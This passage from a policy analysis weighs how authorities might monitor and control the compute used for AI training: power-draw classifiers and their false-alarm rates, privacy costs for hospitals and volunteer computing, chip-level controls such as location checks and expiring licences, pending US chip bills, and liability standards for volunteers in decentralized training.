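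Unfamiliar programs are a more serious problem for scientists than unfamiliar cards, because a regulator can buy one of every card but can't record every program that researchers write. When Rahman and Tajdari withheld one undisguised workload at a time, accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6%. But they give no separate false-positive rate for the 65 scientific runs, so their results don't show how often a climate model or a protein simulation would set off an alarm.

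Other studies from 2026 measure power from outside the chip, which makes the readings harder to forge. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 data-centre card and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their 25 non-AI workloads were mostly single operations, such as sorting a list or multiplying matrices, whereas a real scientific program combines many operations.

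Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, applied the two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published to new recordings. The one that had learned from examples of both ordinary and disguised training flagged every window in which a language model was only reading a user's prompt. The one that had learned without the disguised examples flagged 2.4% of those windows but missed one form of hidden training entirely. The test used one card and one small model, but it suggests that making a classifier harder to fool can also make it more likely to raise false alarms.

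Kimpson's own method needs no examples of AI training. The inspector records the operator's declared work, and the monitor later flags anything that differs. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows in which the model was generating text and 0.1% of those in which the card was idle. During undeclared non-AI work, however, its alarm was on 99.8% of the time, while a conventional classifier raised no alarm. Kimpson counts these alarms as correct because the operator had not declared the work.

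That may suit a company that runs one chatbot, but it would suit a university badly, because hundreds of researchers change their programs from week to week and each program would need a declaration and a recording. One recording session might not be enough. In an exploratory check, a monitor using a short reference from a single day flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days.

A power meter for a whole facility would be less intrusive. Using only simulated data, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking two readings a second could detect at least 96% of undisguised training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of other five-minute periods. The meter detects a regular cycle in power use, and the paper lists harmless sources of such cycles, including non-AI programs that repeat a loop, servers that process prompts in bulk, and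 a card's power management.

### Why most alarms could be false

The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how rare illicit training is. Suppose an authority monitors 1,000,000 harmless machines and 1,000 that are training illicitly, and that Rahman and Tajdari's error rates hold for each machine. The classifier would flag 989 of the illicit machines and 30,600 of the harmless ones, so the share of correct alarms would be

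$$\frac{989}{989 + 30{,}600} \approx 3\%.$$

The same classifier had a precision of 97% in the experiments because 62% of the runs there were training.

This example is limited because the experiments measured error rates over 30-second windows, and a machine produces 2,880 of those a day. If errors were random, a harmless machine would set off about 88 false alarms a day, but the authority could eliminate nearly all of them by acting only when most windows in an hour raise an alarm. Errors that depend on the program are harder to remove because a simulation may repeat the same operations for weeks. If one window resembles training, the next thousand probably will too.

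The 3.06% figure may be too high for ordinary, familiar programs, because the test set also included the disguised runs. A classifier that has to catch those must treat more borderline cases as training. The classifier tested here made almost no errors on undisguised work.

Nobody has proposed monitoring a million home computers in this way. Rahman and Tajdari note that proposals for AI governance generally leave out consumer hardware. They included it to test how well the classifier carried over between cards. If an authority monitored 10,000 harmless clusters and 100 illicit ones with the same error rates, about a quarter of its alarms would be correct. Extending the monitoring to home computers would add many harmless machines and probably few illicit ones.

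Rahman and Tajdari's main answer to false alarms is that the threshold is adjustable. A regulator who suspects a facility can set it low and accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider can set it high to avoid bothering its customers. The table shows how a lower false-positive rate would change the example with a million machines.

| False-positive rate | Harmless machines flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
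|---|---|---|
| 3.06% | 30,600 | 3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 91% |

These shares are somewhat optimistic because they assume that the classifier still catches 98.9% of illicit training, while a higher threshold would miss more of it. Combining evidence over a longer period is a better way to reduce false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues added up the results from successive five-minute windows and raised an alarm only when the total was very unlikely to be due to chance. This produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. The method assumes that errors in different windows are independent, which may not be true in a real facility with a steady background load.

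The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the authority does next. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to investigate but does not establish a violation. A message to the administrator of a university cluster takes up an hour or so. A rule that shut machines down automatically would, at the rates in the first example, stop about 31 harmless machines for every illicit one.

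### When the alarm is correct but the training is harmless

Federated learning is training, so a classifier that identified training perfectly would flag it. The federated tumour model in the previous section needed an estimated $1.9 \times 10^{19}$ operations. One H100 at 40% utilisation could perform them in 13 hours, and if 71 hospitals shared the work equally, each would need about 11 minutes of H100 time. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier is almost as accurate with five-second windows as with longer ones, so it could flag each hospital nearly as soon as training started there.

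None of the signals shows what the training is for or what data it uses. They also don't show that a model has learned anything. Kimpson's monitor flagged every window of a run that computed updates and then discarded them all.

The signals are also a poor guide to the size of a training run. To distinguish training from inference, the version of the classifier that Rahman and Tajdari recommend for practical use relies on patterns rather than absolute levels of power and memory, because those levels vary between cards and are easy to manipulate. The patterns may look much the same in a student's experiment and in one machine's share of a very large run.

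An authority that knows the type of chip can at least put an upper limit on the operations performed. An H100 running at its full rated speed for 16-bit arithmetic needs 117 days to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP, the lowest threshold in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. A rule could therefore ignore training on a single chip until the flagged time reached some number of weeks. This would spare hospitals and most students without requiring them to explain their work.

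Decentralized training spreads the work over many machines, each of which could stay below such a limit. The authority would have to add up their contributions, which requires knowing which machines belong to the same run. Rahman warns that even a regulator that finds one site may be unable to prove that the site is part of a larger operation.

Energy use is another possible measure of size, since every operation consumes some. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) finds that it only loosely limits how much computation a dishonest operator can hide, but that the limit becomes much tighter when the inspector can rerun the declared work and compare. For a hospital, a rerun would require giving the inspector access to patient records or a convincing substitute for them.

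A narrower detector might spare some of these activities. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* (2026) describes one trained only on data from training runs of Llama, Meta's family of language models. It rated the training of Qwen, a different family, as similar to Llama's, and the training of an image network as much less similar. If this holds more widely, a regulator could target large language models and leave medical imaging alone. However, the experiments used a single card, and BERT, an older type of language model that researchers often adapt to clinical text, fell near the boundary. Hospitals that fine-tune language models would probably still trigger the alarm.

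The classifiers do not work on phones as they stand, because they depend on Nvidia's readings or on probes attached to power cables. Google's newer system, which trains keyboard models on its own servers, would be easier to monitor, but even perfect monitoring would show only that the servers were training something.

### What hospitals, phone users and volunteers would disclose

Rahman and Tajdari call their readings content-blind because the classifier has no access to the model, the training data or the program. This is a substantial advantage over inspecting files. A hospital, for example, could share a record of its server's power draw without disclosing anything about a patient.

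Such readings can still be sensitive. On a home computer, a reading every second would show when the owner was using the machine and, over several weeks, when the household was usually awake or away. Faster measurements can reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which physical signals from chips exposed a neural network's design and weights, and other work that reconstructed users' text from a language model's internal routing.

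The researchers sampled the current about ten million times a second, but accuracy fell only from 97% to 95% when they used one sample in 256. A rule could therefore cap the sampling rate and forbid the authority to keep raw recordings, with little loss of detection. Whether a given cap would prevent such leaks needs separate testing.

Monitoring that doesn't inspect the content of a workload protects people's privacy only until an alarm prompts an authority to investigate. An authority that wants to know why a hospital is training a model, or how large the whole training run is, needs information that the readings do not contain.

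| Group | What the readings show | What an inquiry might demand |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | When their servers train and for how long | Lists of partners, code, model updates, patient records |
| Phone users | Nothing about individuals, if the authority monitors only the company's servers | Which phones took part and what each one sent |
| Volunteers | When a home computer is busy | The owner's identity and access to a private machine |

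Some of these demands would conflict with secure aggregation, a technique that keeps individual updates hidden even from the server that combines them. An update can reveal something about the data that produced it, so each pair of phones agrees on a random number for every entry of the update. One phone adds the number and the other subtracts it. If phone A has the update $u_A$, phone B has $u_B$, and their shared random numbers are $r$, the server receives

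$$(u_A + r) + (u_B - r) = u_A + u_B.$$

Each message looks random on its own, but together they add up to the exact sum. A rule that required the coordinator to keep every participant's update for inspection would make this protection impossible. The coordinator does know the size of the model, the number of rounds and roughly how many phones took part, which is enough to estimate the total computation, as in the Gboard example. A drafter who needs only the size of a run can ask for those figures without requesting the individual updates.

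Google's newer system poses a similar problem for inspectors because its protected hardware hides users' data even from Google. The company could not hand over readable data without redesigning the system, but inspectors could examine the training program and its configuration.

Health-data law adds further limits. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives health data special protection and restricts its transfer to other countries. In the United States, privacy rules under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act restrict what hospitals may share about identifiable patients, but allow disclosures that another law requires. Sharing a record of power draw would rarely raise an issue under either law, but sharing patient records certainly would, and sharing model updates might if someone could use them to learn about a particular patient.

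The conflict is greatest under an international agreement. The treaty draft would let inspectors examine a developer's code and data for training runs above $10^{22}$ FLOP. In the example of hospitals fine-tuning a language model, training exceeded that threshold on the seventh pass through the records. A national law could give the country's own officials a legal basis for access, but foreign inspectors would also have to satisfy the rules on data transfers, and many hospitals join a federation precisely because their records stay where they are. The treaty could avoid much of this conflict by accepting estimates of computation for medical projects and limiting any inspection of records to the hospital's own premises.

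### The cost of readings that an authority can trust

Rahman and Tajdari take their readings through software that the machine's owner controls, so a dishonest owner could forge the readings. They say a working system would also need a protected path for reading the counters, a hardware-based signature on the results, and a check at start-up that nobody has replaced the monitoring program.

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the H100 has no sealed log of its use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or suppress its counters. The paper also reviews repeated successful attacks on the protected areas that chip makers build into processors. An attack on Nvidia's version cost little.

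Nobody sells compliant hardware yet, so its price is unknown, but the burden would fall unevenly. If existing chips could not comply, replacing the 300 H100s in Princeton's cluster would cost more than nine million dollars at the price the treaty draft assumes. A company that buys new chips every year or two would comply sooner and more cheaply than a university that keeps its machines for much longer. Volunteers would be worse off still, because BOINC's 131,000 computers belong to private individuals, many of whom would have to give up control over part of their machine to keep donating computing time.

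The alternatives have costs of their own:

- An external probe avoids trusting the owner's software. Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that it requires physical access and probably a continuous presence on site, which is feasible in a data centre and absurd in a private home.
- Monfared and colleagues propose sending a chip small computing tasks and timing its answers, since a busy chip responds more slowly. This works without trusted hardware, but some versions add considerable power use and heat, and on a volunteer's computer the tasks would compete with the science.
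- Detailed profiling tools record far more about a program than the nine standard readings. According to Rahman and Tajdari, one monitoring proposal based on such a tool would make programs take between 13 and 54 times as long.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) analyzes how to enforce AI agreements but leaves out consumer graphics cards. It concludes that monitoring remains workable even at low compute thresholds, partly because it excludes older and general-purpose chips without built-in security. This conclusion therefore does not extend to the computers that volunteer science depends on.

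### Searching internet traffic

Traffic monitoring would look for decentralized training on the network, without needing access to the chips. Internet providers can see which addresses exchange data, how much and when, so a group of machines that regularly exchange large updates might stand out.

Low-communication training could make a language model and a medical model almost indistinguishable by upload volume. The 20-gigabyte update of a ten-billion-parameter language model would be noticeable on a home connection. However, Rahman's simulations assume that developers can compress updates about 150-fold, which the Covenant-72B project came close to doing. That would reduce the update to about 130 megabytes, close to the 120 megabytes that each hospital uploads for the tumour model. Either upload would be about the size of a backup of a few dozen photographs.

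The timing of network traffic does not help much in identifying AI training, because backups, security cameras and BOINC projects also send data at intervals. Rahman rates monitoring by internet providers as very low in effectiveness and medium in burden. Koopmanschap and Barten find that external traffic is only a weak signal even for a central cluster.

Monitoring within cloud companies is a more limited option. Kryś and colleagues suggest that data volumes and addresses might expose a developer who had split one training run among several providers. But the providers would have to share information about their customers, who include hospitals and universities.

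A general search would seriously intrude on people's privacy even if it never identified a volunteer as a suspect. The authority would not know in advance who was taking part, so it would have to collect records of who everyone communicates with. The EU's Court of Justice has held since 2016 that governments may not require such blanket retention of traffic data to fight ordinary crime, although it has allowed exceptions for serious threats to national security. A traffic-monitoring rule in Europe would have to fit within one of those exceptions.

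*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports a broader objection from Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, who sees AI computing as nothing more than ordinary computing spread over many machines. Regulating AI computing specifically would require controlling the infrastructure that everyone else uses too, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. This objection applies much more strongly to searching every household's traffic than to monitoring a few registered data centres, where it goes too far because the authority knows the owner and can ask what a machine is doing.

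## Controls on consumer graphics cards and research hardware

Some controls would act on the chip itself, by checking where it is, stopping it when a licence runs out, or limiting its speed or connections. Their burden depends mostly on which chips they cover. The American bills that came closest to becoming law in December 2026 leave out consumer graphics cards, so they would hardly affect volunteers. Stricter designs are still only proposals, but a government that wanted to stop decentralized training on gaming computers would have to extend some control to consumer cards.

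The table shows the burden each control would impose if it applied to all three of the following machines. The first is a volunteer's gaming PC that runs Folding@home overnight. The second is a hospital server that has data-centre cards, holds patient records and may have no internet connection. The third is a laboratory workstation that runs Linux on several cards, some of them bought second-hand.

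| Control | Volunteer's PC | Hospital server | Laboratory workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Must be online to answer checks | Needs a gap in the firewall or a visit from an inspector | Second-hand cards may lack a valid registration |
| Expiring licences | Games and science both slow down if renewal fails | Staff must carry licences to an isolated machine | Old cards work only while someone still issues licences |
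| Limits on which chips may communicate | None with a single card | Replacing a failed card needs new authorisation | Cards from different sources cannot exchange data at full speed |
| Performance caps | Slower science if the cap is broad or misfires | Slower training and image analysis | Slower experiments |
| Sales limits | Higher prices for the next card | Delays in expanding or repairing the server | More reliance on used cards |

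### Location verification

The usual design relies on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware, and the server times the reply. If the reply takes time $t$, the chip can be no further away than

$$d = \frac{ct}{2},$$

where $c$ is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. A hospital in Germany whose chip answered a server in Frankfurt within 10 milliseconds would have to be within 1,500 kilometres of it. If a firewall and a busy network stretched the reply to 40 milliseconds, the limit would grow to 6,000 kilometres, a circle that includes the western edge of China. A slow connection never makes an honest chip appear to be in the wrong place, but it can leave the check inconclusive.

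*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers to run the checks would cost less than a million dollars over several years. That estimate does not include work by the chips' owners. A hospital that keeps its server off the internet to protect patient records would have to open a connection or accept inspections instead. A volunteer's PC may be switched off for months, and its failure to respond would look the same as a smuggled card's.

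The consequences of a failed check therefore matter more than its accuracy. A mild rule would ask the owner for an explanation. A harsher rule, called region locking, would disable any chip whose location the authority cannot confirm, so a network fault would stop the owner's computer from working.

Second-hand cards are harder to check if the check depends on a registry of owners. Private sellers often keep no records, so a student could buy a card that is still registered to someone else. Drafters could reduce this problem by letting the current holder register a card without proving every earlier sale.

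Open-source drivers are another weak point, as Nvidia's history shows. From 2014, the company's new cards required firmware (the software built into a device) signed by Nvidia. Nouveau, a driver written mostly by volunteers, could not raise these cards' clock speeds, so for years anyone using it got far less than the cards' full speed. Nvidia later supplied firmware that solved this for cards from its 2018 generation onwards. A location check in such firmware could work with any driver that passed on its messages, but a check inside Nvidia's closed driver would exclude the open ones.

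### Licences that expire

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews an offline licensing design by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, in which an expired licence cuts the chip to 1% of its normal performance. At that speed, a five-hour Folding@home task would take three weeks. Another design gives the chip an allowance of operations instead of an expiry date. This would suit an occasional volunteer better, because the allowance would not run down while the computer was off.

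A licence is a small file, so a technician could in principle carry it to a hospital server on a memory stick. It would be harder to keep issuing licences for as long as people use the chips. In October 2025, Nvidia ended regular driver updates for its GTX 10 series, first sold in 2016. Those cards still run on older drivers, and many are good enough for volunteer projects. If they depended on expiring licences, they would become nearly useless once the issuer lost interest, went bankrupt or fell out with the owner's government.

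A failure of the licensing system would hit every covered machine at about the same time. On 12 August 2008, companies around the world could not start virtual machines on a new version of VMware's server software because VMware had mistakenly left an expiry date in the code. VMware issued a fix within a day or so and could easily reach its customers, but a volunteer who had not touched a computer's settings for a year might never learn about such a fix.

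Long licences are the simplest protection against server outages. If licences lasted 90 days and chips renewed them every 30, the server would have to fail for 60 days before the first regularly connected machine stopped. A rule could also require chips to keep working when the authority's server is down. This would make the control easier to evade by deliberately blocking the connection, but for a gaming card in a student's workstation, a needless shutdown seems worse.

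*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates the licensing mechanism as needing research, and cites estimates that comparable hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread. Rahman adds that many existing chips could never receive the mechanism. Old university machines would therefore escape at first, but so would anyone who used old chips for an unlawful run. An authority would then be under pressure to restrict unlicensed cards in other ways, such as banning their resale.

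### When Sony removed Linux from the PlayStation 3

Manufacturers can withdraw functions that scientists rely on, as Sony did with Linux on the PlayStation 3. Owners of early models could install Linux, and the console had a fast processor at a low price. Gaurav Khanna, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth, linked several consoles to simulate black holes. The US Air Force Research Laboratory bought more than 2,000.

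In March 2010 Sony announced that an update due on 1 April would remove the option to install Linux on the PlayStation 3. It cited security, a few weeks after the hacker George Hotz claimed to have broken the console's protections. Owners who refused the update would lose online play and the ability to run some new games. Most research clusters needed neither, so they refused it and kept running Linux.

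Repairs were the main difficulty. The Air Force laboratory told the news site Ars Technica that it would keep using its consoles, but that broken ones would become hard to replace because Sony returned refurbished consoles with the new software. The laboratory still opened a supercomputer with about 1,700 consoles that December. Private owners sued Sony, which settled for 3.75 million dollars in 2018. The removal did little for security, since hackers published the console's master signing key within a year.

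Folding@home also used the PlayStation 3 but avoided the problem because its program ran under Sony's own operating system rather than Linux. More than 15 million people took part before Sony ended the service in 2012. In both cases, volunteers depended on Sony's goodwill.

The update was milder than an expiring licence, because scientists could decline it and their machines kept working. The owner of a chip that needs a new licence every few months would not have that option. The episode also shows that an exemption for existing machines should cover repairs and replacement parts, or it will lose its effect as the machines break.

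### Limits on which chips may communicate

The "fixed set" design by Kulp and colleagues targets clusters. It lets chips in an authorised group exchange data at full speed but slows their connections to any other chip. A related proposal that arose from a US government request for comments would limit those outside connections to less than one gigabyte a second.

This would not affect a volunteer with one card. A hospital that bought a complete eight-card server would probably notice no difference until it replaced a failed card with one from outside the group. Laboratories would have the most trouble, because they often add cards one at a time. Two cards in a recent workstation can exchange roughly 30 gigabytes a second, so a limit of one gigabyte a second would slow their communication about thirtyfold. Protein simulations and climate models spread over several cards would slow down badly,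 because they exchange data at every step.

The fixed set would hardly affect decentralized training, although Rahman expects it to block the communication that low-communication training depends on. Its limit of one gigabyte a second is 8,000 megabits a second, while Rahman's simulated runs need less than 40. At that limit, even the uncompressed 20-gigabyte update of a ten-billion-parameter model would take 20 seconds to send, compared with about nine minutes over a good home connection.

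A much lower limit would not solve this. A card passes its results to the computer it sits in, which can send them anywhere, and the card cannot detect whether they will end up on another card. To stop training updates, the limit would have to cover everything that leaves the card, including simulation results. The fixed set places a high burden on laboratories and does very little to control decentralized training.

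### Performance caps and Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already tried to slow one use of its consumer cards without slowing others. In February 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards, it launched the RTX 3060 with Lite Hash Rate, a limiter that detected signs of Ethereum mining and roughly halved the card's mining speed. In May, Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made cards of several other models, but not to cards already sold.

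Nvidia's mining limiter failed repeatedly. In March 2021 the company released a test driver that accidentally disabled it on some RTX 3060 cards. In May 2022 NiceHash, a company that makes mining software, announced that it could restore full mining speed. Ethereum ended mining that September, which removed the reason for the limiter.

There appears to be no well-documented case of the limiter slowing Folding@home, BOINC or other scientific software. Nobody seems to have tested this systematically, so rare errors may have gone unnoticed. But the limiter ran on a great many cards for more than a year, so a common fault would probably have been noticed.

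AI training would be much harder to single out than Ethereum mining, which was one fixed procedure with an unusual pattern of memory use. Training consists largely of matrix multiplication, which finished AI models, scientific programs and the software that sharpens images in games also use. A limiter could instead rely on the classifiers from the previous section, but each false alarm would then slow someone's work before anyone had checked it.

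A cap on one kind of arithmetic would be less harmful than a cap on the whole chip. Nvidia's RTX 5090 D, a gaming card it launched for China in January 2025, has about 29% less AI performance than the standard model but the same number of ordinary processing cores. Protein simulations mostly use those cores, so such a cap would largely spare them, but it would still affect laboratories that study neural networks and hospitals that train them.

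### Limits on sale and use

Contracts can restrict how research hardware is used without changing the hardware. In late 2017 Nvidia changed the driver licence for its GeForce gaming cards to forbid their use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. The obvious targets were companies that rented out servers with gaming cards, since Nvidia's data-centre cards could cost ten times as much for similar work.

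University groups used the same cheap cards, often in shared machine rooms. After complaints, Nvidia said it did not intend to prohibit non-commercial or other research use below the scale of a data centre. The licence did not define a data centre or mention research. Nvidia kept the clause but does not seem to have sued any university.

The assurance probably satisfied most researchers, but it gave a cautious university lawyer little to rely on, because a company can change its policy more easily than its contracts. An exemption from a government control should be written into the rule itself and defined clearly enough for a department to determine whether 20 gaming cards in a basement are exempt.

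Export limits have also reached gaming cards. US rules announced in October 2023 score a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number. At 16-bit precision, the RTX 4090 gaming card performs about 330 trillion operations a second, so its score is

$$330 \times 16 \approx 5{,}300.$$

The RTX 4090's score was above 4,800, the limit at which the rules covered even chips made for consumers. Exporters could use an easier process for such cards, which required them to notify the government before shipping to China. At the end of 2023 Nvidia launched a Chinese version, the RTX 4090 D, with 11% fewer cores and a score of about 4,700.

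A Chinese laboratory could therefore still buy a card nearly as fast, although the unrestricted version became scarce and expensive. Later limits may matter more to researchers, because a revised RTX 5090 D appeared in 2025 with 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32, and memory determines how large a model fits on one card. Cards that people already owned kept working, and there is no apparent effect on volunteer computing. Mistakes in sales limits do less harm than mistakes in expiring licences, because they affect future purchases but do not interrupt current work.

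### Where the American bills stand

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had cleared three chip bills for inclusion in the annual defence bill. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. Two of the chip bills concern chips, and the third, the Match Act, concerns chipmaking equipment.

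The Chip Security Act could require location verification. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version its sponsor offered in June, would give the Department of Commerce a year to require a way of checking whether exported AI chips have reached a forbidden destination. The department could accept on-site audits, statements from trusted companies, or timed signals of the kind described above, and could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user.

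The June text is restrained in several ways:

- It excludes chips and products that are not designed or marketed for data centres.
- It does not apply to chips in the United States.
- It does not direct the department to require off-switches, region locks or other mechanisms that reduce what a chip can do.
- It does not direct the department to require physical changes to hardware for location checks.

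The last two provisions prevent anyone from reading the act as an order to impose such measures, but they are weaker than prohibitions because they leave the department's other powers intact.

The exclusion of consumer cards was added after the original bill. The 2025 Senate text on GovInfo defined the covered chips by their export classes, and the RTX 4090 had been in one of those classes since 2023. A July 2025 draft on the House Rules Committee's website would have let the department narrow the definition to products marketed for AI data centres. By June 2026 the exclusion was part of the definition itself. Eastland reports that the bills changed little on their way into the final package.

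The AI Overwatch Act restricts chip sales to China and a few other countries. It passed its House committee by 42 votes to 2 in January, and its sponsor, Brian Mast, says it is not about children playing Halo (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The text in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Mast, 2026) is consistent with that statement, since it requires licences to export powerful chips to those countries but has the same exclusion for products outside data centres.

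Industry had called location tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a member of Congress who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this at the time. Eastland reports that the company later said it would require foreign firms renting out its chips to install software that can track the chips' location. This makes location checks on data-centre chips look practical, at least where the operator cooperates, but it does not show that they would work on millions of privately owned gaming cards.

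The Chip Security Act could still affect a hospital in Germany with a server of H100s. Only American-headquartered companies, their subsidiaries and organisations that the Commerce Department considers reliable may vouch for their own chips, so the hospital might need an audit or a location signal. The act also covers transfers within a foreign country, so selling the server to a nearby university could trigger the requirement even if the hospital bought it before the act. The department could reduce this burden by recognising accredited hospitals and universities as reliable.

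### Does excluding consumer cards keep the burden low?

Rahman rates the burden of a chip registry with location verification as low and recommends a memory threshold that would exclude ordinary workstations. The American bills support the low rating for volunteers, because a Folding@home participant with a GeForce card would have no new duties, in the United States or abroad.

Many laboratories own both consumer and data-centre cards. A research group may have GeForce cards in its desktop computers and a few used A100s, an older data-centre model, in a server. The Chip Security Act has no exception for small numbers of chips, so a group outside the United States could have to account for its A100s if it bought them after the rules took effect, even if its experiments were small.

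Without the exclusion, the definition in Mast's text would cover a large share of the cards that volunteers and laboratories use. Under its speed limits, a chip counts as powerful if it scores at least 1,600 in total and at least 3.2 per square millimetre of silicon. The RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020, would qualify because it scores about 2,270 on a chip of 628 square millimetres, or 3.6 per square millimetre. Many later gaming cards would also qualify.

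Marketing is an unstable basis for this exclusion. Nvidia uses the same chip design in the RTX 4090 and the L40S, a data-centre card, so the two differ partly in how Nvidia sells them. If a manufacturer began advertising a workstation card for small server rooms, every laboratory that had bought one could fall under the rule. Drafters could avoid this by fixing a product's status when it is first sold and publishing a list of exempt models.

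Excluding consumer cards also weakens enforcement. A control that left them out would have missed most of the machines in the Agora run. If a control spares volunteers by excluding their hardware, it can't stop decentralized training on that same hardware.

The effect of excluding consumer cards depends on whom the control is meant to stop. Rahman's well-funded developer would choose data-centre chips anyway, because they have more memory and a single H100 trains about as fast as six RTX 4090s. Matching the treaty draft's limit of 16 H100s would take almost a hundred RTX 4090s. Excluding consumer cards therefore barely weakens a control aimed at that developer, and it spares a great many people. It would make a control aimed at a large group of volunteers almost useless, though, and a government that wanted to close the gap would have to accept the burdens that the bills now avoid. Some supporters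 already want stricter bills. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, calls for faster deadlines, unannounced inspections and compulsory records of where exported chips are. None of these demands would extend the bills to gaming cards, but later amendments could, and a low estimate of the burden would then no longer apply.

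## Liability for participants, coordinators and software authors

Liability applies to people rather than chips, so it could cover the owners of gaming cards that the American chip bills leave out. Its burden would depend on which people it covered and what a prosecutor had to prove about them. Rahman's comparison of countermeasures does not include liability for participants. Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, states must not permit anyone in their jurisdiction to conduct a prohibited training run. Each state would have to decide who "conducts" a run on machines owned by hundreds of strangers. No country appears to have such a liability rule yet, so most of the evidence comes from prosecutions over other networks and software.

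### What each party can know and control

A liability rule could apply to the owner of a contributing machine, the institution that hosts it (such as an employer or university), the coordinator who combines the results, the author of the software, and the internet provider. The table shows what the first four can know and control.

| Activity | Machine's owner | Host institution | Coordinator | Software author |
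|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone federation | Can find out that the keyboard learns from typing and opt out, but cannot choose the model | Usually none | The company chooses the model and can stop training at any time | Usually the same company |
| Hospital federation | The hospital, which knows the model and its partners from its agreements and can withdraw | The same hospital | A consortium or lead institution sets the model and the rules | Often an outside company, which may not know who uses its program |
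| Folding@home | Can pick a disease and stop at any time, but cannot check the tasks | Can notice the program and forbid it | The project's scientists choose the simulations | Largely the project itself |
| BOINC project | Can pick a project and leave it, but cannot check the tasks | Can notice the program and forbid it | The research group that runs the project's server | BOINC's developers, who cannot prevent anyone from starting a project |
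| Open training network | Knows which model the network advertises and can leave, but cannot stop the run | Can notice the program and forbid it | Whoever sets the model's size and admits machines, or possibly nobody after launch | Often the start-up behind the run, but others can reuse public code |

The internet provider is in the same position in all five activities because it sees only encrypted traffic. The only strong measure it can take is to disconnect the customer, which would cut off an entire household or hospital.

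Coordinators know and control more than participants or software authors do. Barbereau and colleagues point out that in federated learning, the coordinator decides how and when to combine updates and is responsible for meeting legal requirements. Participants will not collaborate unless they trust the coordinator.

The other parties know much less. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses the "accountability horizon", which means that companies can see little of an AI supply chain beyond their own contractual partners. A volunteer usually deals only with the project. Some BOINC volunteers join through Science United, which picks projects for them based on the fields of research they choose, so they may not know which project their computer is working for. Open-source developers often have no contractual partners, since anyone can download their code.

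The same software can serve different activities. Flower Labs makes a widely used open-source framework for federated learning, and Kryś and colleagues count the company among the start-ups behind decentralized training. If its programmers were liable for every prohibited run that used their code, they might restrict or withdraw a tool that medical researchers also use.

### One volunteer under three standards

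Suppose a volunteer runs an RTX 4090 gaming card for eight hours a night over 60 nights. The project advertises a small translation model, but its organisers secretly train a model with $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, just above the treaty draft's ban. If the card works at a sixth of the speed of an H100 at 40% utilisation, the volunteer contributes

$$6.6 \times 10^{13} \times 60 \times 8 \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.1 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP},$$

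about a ten-thousandth of the total. The volunteer's program handles only one slice of the model and does not show how many other machines are taking part.

Strict liability would make volunteers liable for contributing, whatever the project had claimed. Prosecutors like this standard because they don't have to prove what anyone knew. Courts and legislatures usually reserve it for people who can reduce a risk or include it in their prices, such as companies that use explosives. A volunteer can do neither, and can avoid the risk only by not taking part. If the law divided a million-dollar fine proportionally, a volunteer's share would be about 100 dollars, but if each participant were liable for the whole sum, the authority could demand it all from whichever volunteer was easiest to find.

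The treaty draft's definition of a cluster makes strict liability even harsher. Chips count as one cluster if they "are networked to perform workloads together", wherever they are. Scher and colleagues set the limit at 16 H100s so that ordinary people would not break it, and a single gaming card is far below that. But a network of about a hundred RTX 4090s would exceed it, so a volunteer could become part of an illegal cluster because a stranger joined the network. Read literally, the definition would also cover Folding@home, which does not train AI models.

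Under negligence, the volunteer is liable only for failing to take reasonable care. An American court gave a well-known formula for this in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A person is careless if

$$B < P \times L,$$

where $B$ is the burden of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the harm. The run needs about 10,000 such volunteers. If each spent an hour reading the project's code, they would spend 10,000 hours and still not learn how long the run would last or how many machines would join. The coordinator could keep a running total automatically, at almost no cost. Negligence therefore places most of the duty on the coordinator. The volunteer would probably be liable only after ignoring a clear warning, such as a public counter that had passed the legal limit. But nobody can be sure in advance what a court will consider reasonable, and a cautious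 university may forbid participation rather than find out.

Under knowledge-based liability, volunteers are liable only if they keep contributing to a run they know is unlawful. American criminal law generally treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so people cannot escape liability by refusing to look at evidence they already suspect exists. The volunteer in this case would not be liable. If an authority then published the project's name and notified participants, those who kept contributing would be liable.

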